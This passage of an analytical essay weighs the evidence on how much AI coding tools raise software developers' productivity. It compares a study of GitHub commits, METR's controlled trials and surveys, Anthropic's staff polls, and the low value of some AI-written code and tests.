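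Errors in measuring AI use push the estimate the other way. The study's five million functions are spread over so many developers and 24 quarters that each person has only a handful in a typical quarter. If someone has four functions in a quarter and the classifier mislabels one, that person's measured AI use is off by 25 percentage points. Such errors make people's AI use appear to change when it hasn't. Their output doesn't change to match, so the measured link between the two gets weaker. If half the variation in measured AI use were random error, a real increase of 7.2% would show up as 3.6%. Daniotti and colleagues report that their estimates rise substantially when they correct for this, and they regard the uncorrected ones as probable lower bounds.

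The researchers also averaged the results of earlier experiments, most of which measured how quickly people finished tasks, and calculated a gain of 6.0% to 15.7% at 29% AI use. That is two to four times their own estimate but well below 41%.

The difference by experience suggests that AI's share of code may not match its share of the work. The newest GitHub users had the highest AI share, 37%, but early-career developers had no detectable gain in output. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers are quicker to spot mistakes in AI code. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), however, cites field experiments by Cui and colleagues in which output rose by 26% on average, with larger gains for developers with shorter tenure.

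The small rise in commits also suggests that AI mostly replaced hand-written code in this sample. If the number of new functions grew in line with commits, people wrote 26% fewer by hand (0.71 × 1.036 = 0.74). At Anthropic in 2026, by contrast, most of Claude's code was additional. The developers may have spent any time they saved on private projects or away from the computer, neither of which would show up in public commits.

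### Staff estimates and controlled trials

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases. It also calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

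There is good reason to distrust such estimates. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced open-source developers chose their own tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

That slowdown is out of date. When METR repeated the trial from August 2025, ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. The real speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it, which would have shown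 a large gain.

METR has since run a pilot that gave everyone the same task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that newer models help more, at least on a well-defined task, but the pilot didn't measure the total gain from AI because nobody worked without it.

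Even an accurate estimate of speed can overstate the gain in value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked the question. For example, people may use AI to build a low-value dashboard in an hour that would once have taken a week. The sample was far from random, and about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

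The multiples can be converted into something closer to a share of work. If someone produces 2.5 times as much with AI as without it, 60% of the output (1 − 1 ÷ 2.5) depends on AI.

| Evidence | AI share of code | Output with AI ÷ output without | Part of output that depends on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits, *Science* study | 29% | 1.036 | 3% |
| Earlier experiments, adjusted to 29% AI use | 29% | 1.06 to 1.157 | 6% to 14% |
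| Kwa's estimate for Anthropic researchers, second quarter of 2026 | More than 80% | About 2.5 | About 60% |
| Anthropic's staff poll, March 2026 | More than 80% by May | About 4 | About 75% |

The last column is below the AI share in every row. The gap is widest for the 2024 tools, and it could be quite small for Anthropic if its staff's self-reports are accurate. I would put more weight on Kwa's figure than on the poll because self-reports have been so far off, but Kwa's figure comes from a model based on a count of lines.

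METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which also fits a gain well below eightfold. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and a tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Progress on models also depends on computing power, so this isn't a direct measure of staff productivity. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

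Research on other companies hasn't produced an agreed number either. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes across the studies they reviewed, and a typical study used about five. They conclude that AI assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for all settings.

### Code that nobody would have written otherwise

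In Anthropic's August 2025 survey, employees estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't have happened without Claude. That work included tests, documentation, data dashboards and experiments that weren't worth doing by hand. Anthropic also found that 8.6% of tasks in Claude Code were small repairs that people usually put off.

This work may have little value, since nobody had bothered to do it before. METR uses the name "Cadillac task" for something a person does only because AI has made it easy, and which is worth much less than the time saved would suggest. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete redo of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Some AI code may have no use at all. A programmer commenting on Greenblatt's article described apparently AI-written software in which three-quarters of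 the access points for other programs were never used. Greenblatt argues that easy-to-produce, low-value code of this kind raises the AI share while adding little to output, and guessed in 2025 that even a 90% share would less than double engineers' productivity.

The wider market shows signs of the same thing. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites research by Demirer and colleagues, who found more new applications in software marketplaces but no matching rise in total use.

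However, people leave plenty of useful work undone because it is slow and dull. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of API errors (failures when one program calls another) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. That is roughly one fix per working day, a believable pace for someone tracking down bugs in unfamiliar code.

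Those fixes were worth less than four years of an engineer's salary, since Anthropic could have assigned an engineer to the job and evidently had better uses for one. But a thousandfold drop in errors is clearly worth something. Kwa offers a way to set a minimum. If AI does 25 hours' worth of work in one hour of a person's time, and that person could have spent the hour on important code instead, the work should be worth at least one hour of important coding, or 4% of the value of 25 such hours. This assumes that people choose sensibly how to spend their time, and Kwa acknowledges that some may use AI to write code because it's fun.

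Line counts are hardest to interpret for tests. Suppose an engineer writes a 20-line function by hand and an agent adds 100 lines of tests. The AI share is 83%, although the engineer wrote all the code that users will run. One commenter had often seen tests, comments and error handling reach five times the length of the main code, but still thought they had "real, if marginal, value". That seems about right for many of them, but a test that catches a serious bug before release could be worth more than the function it checks.
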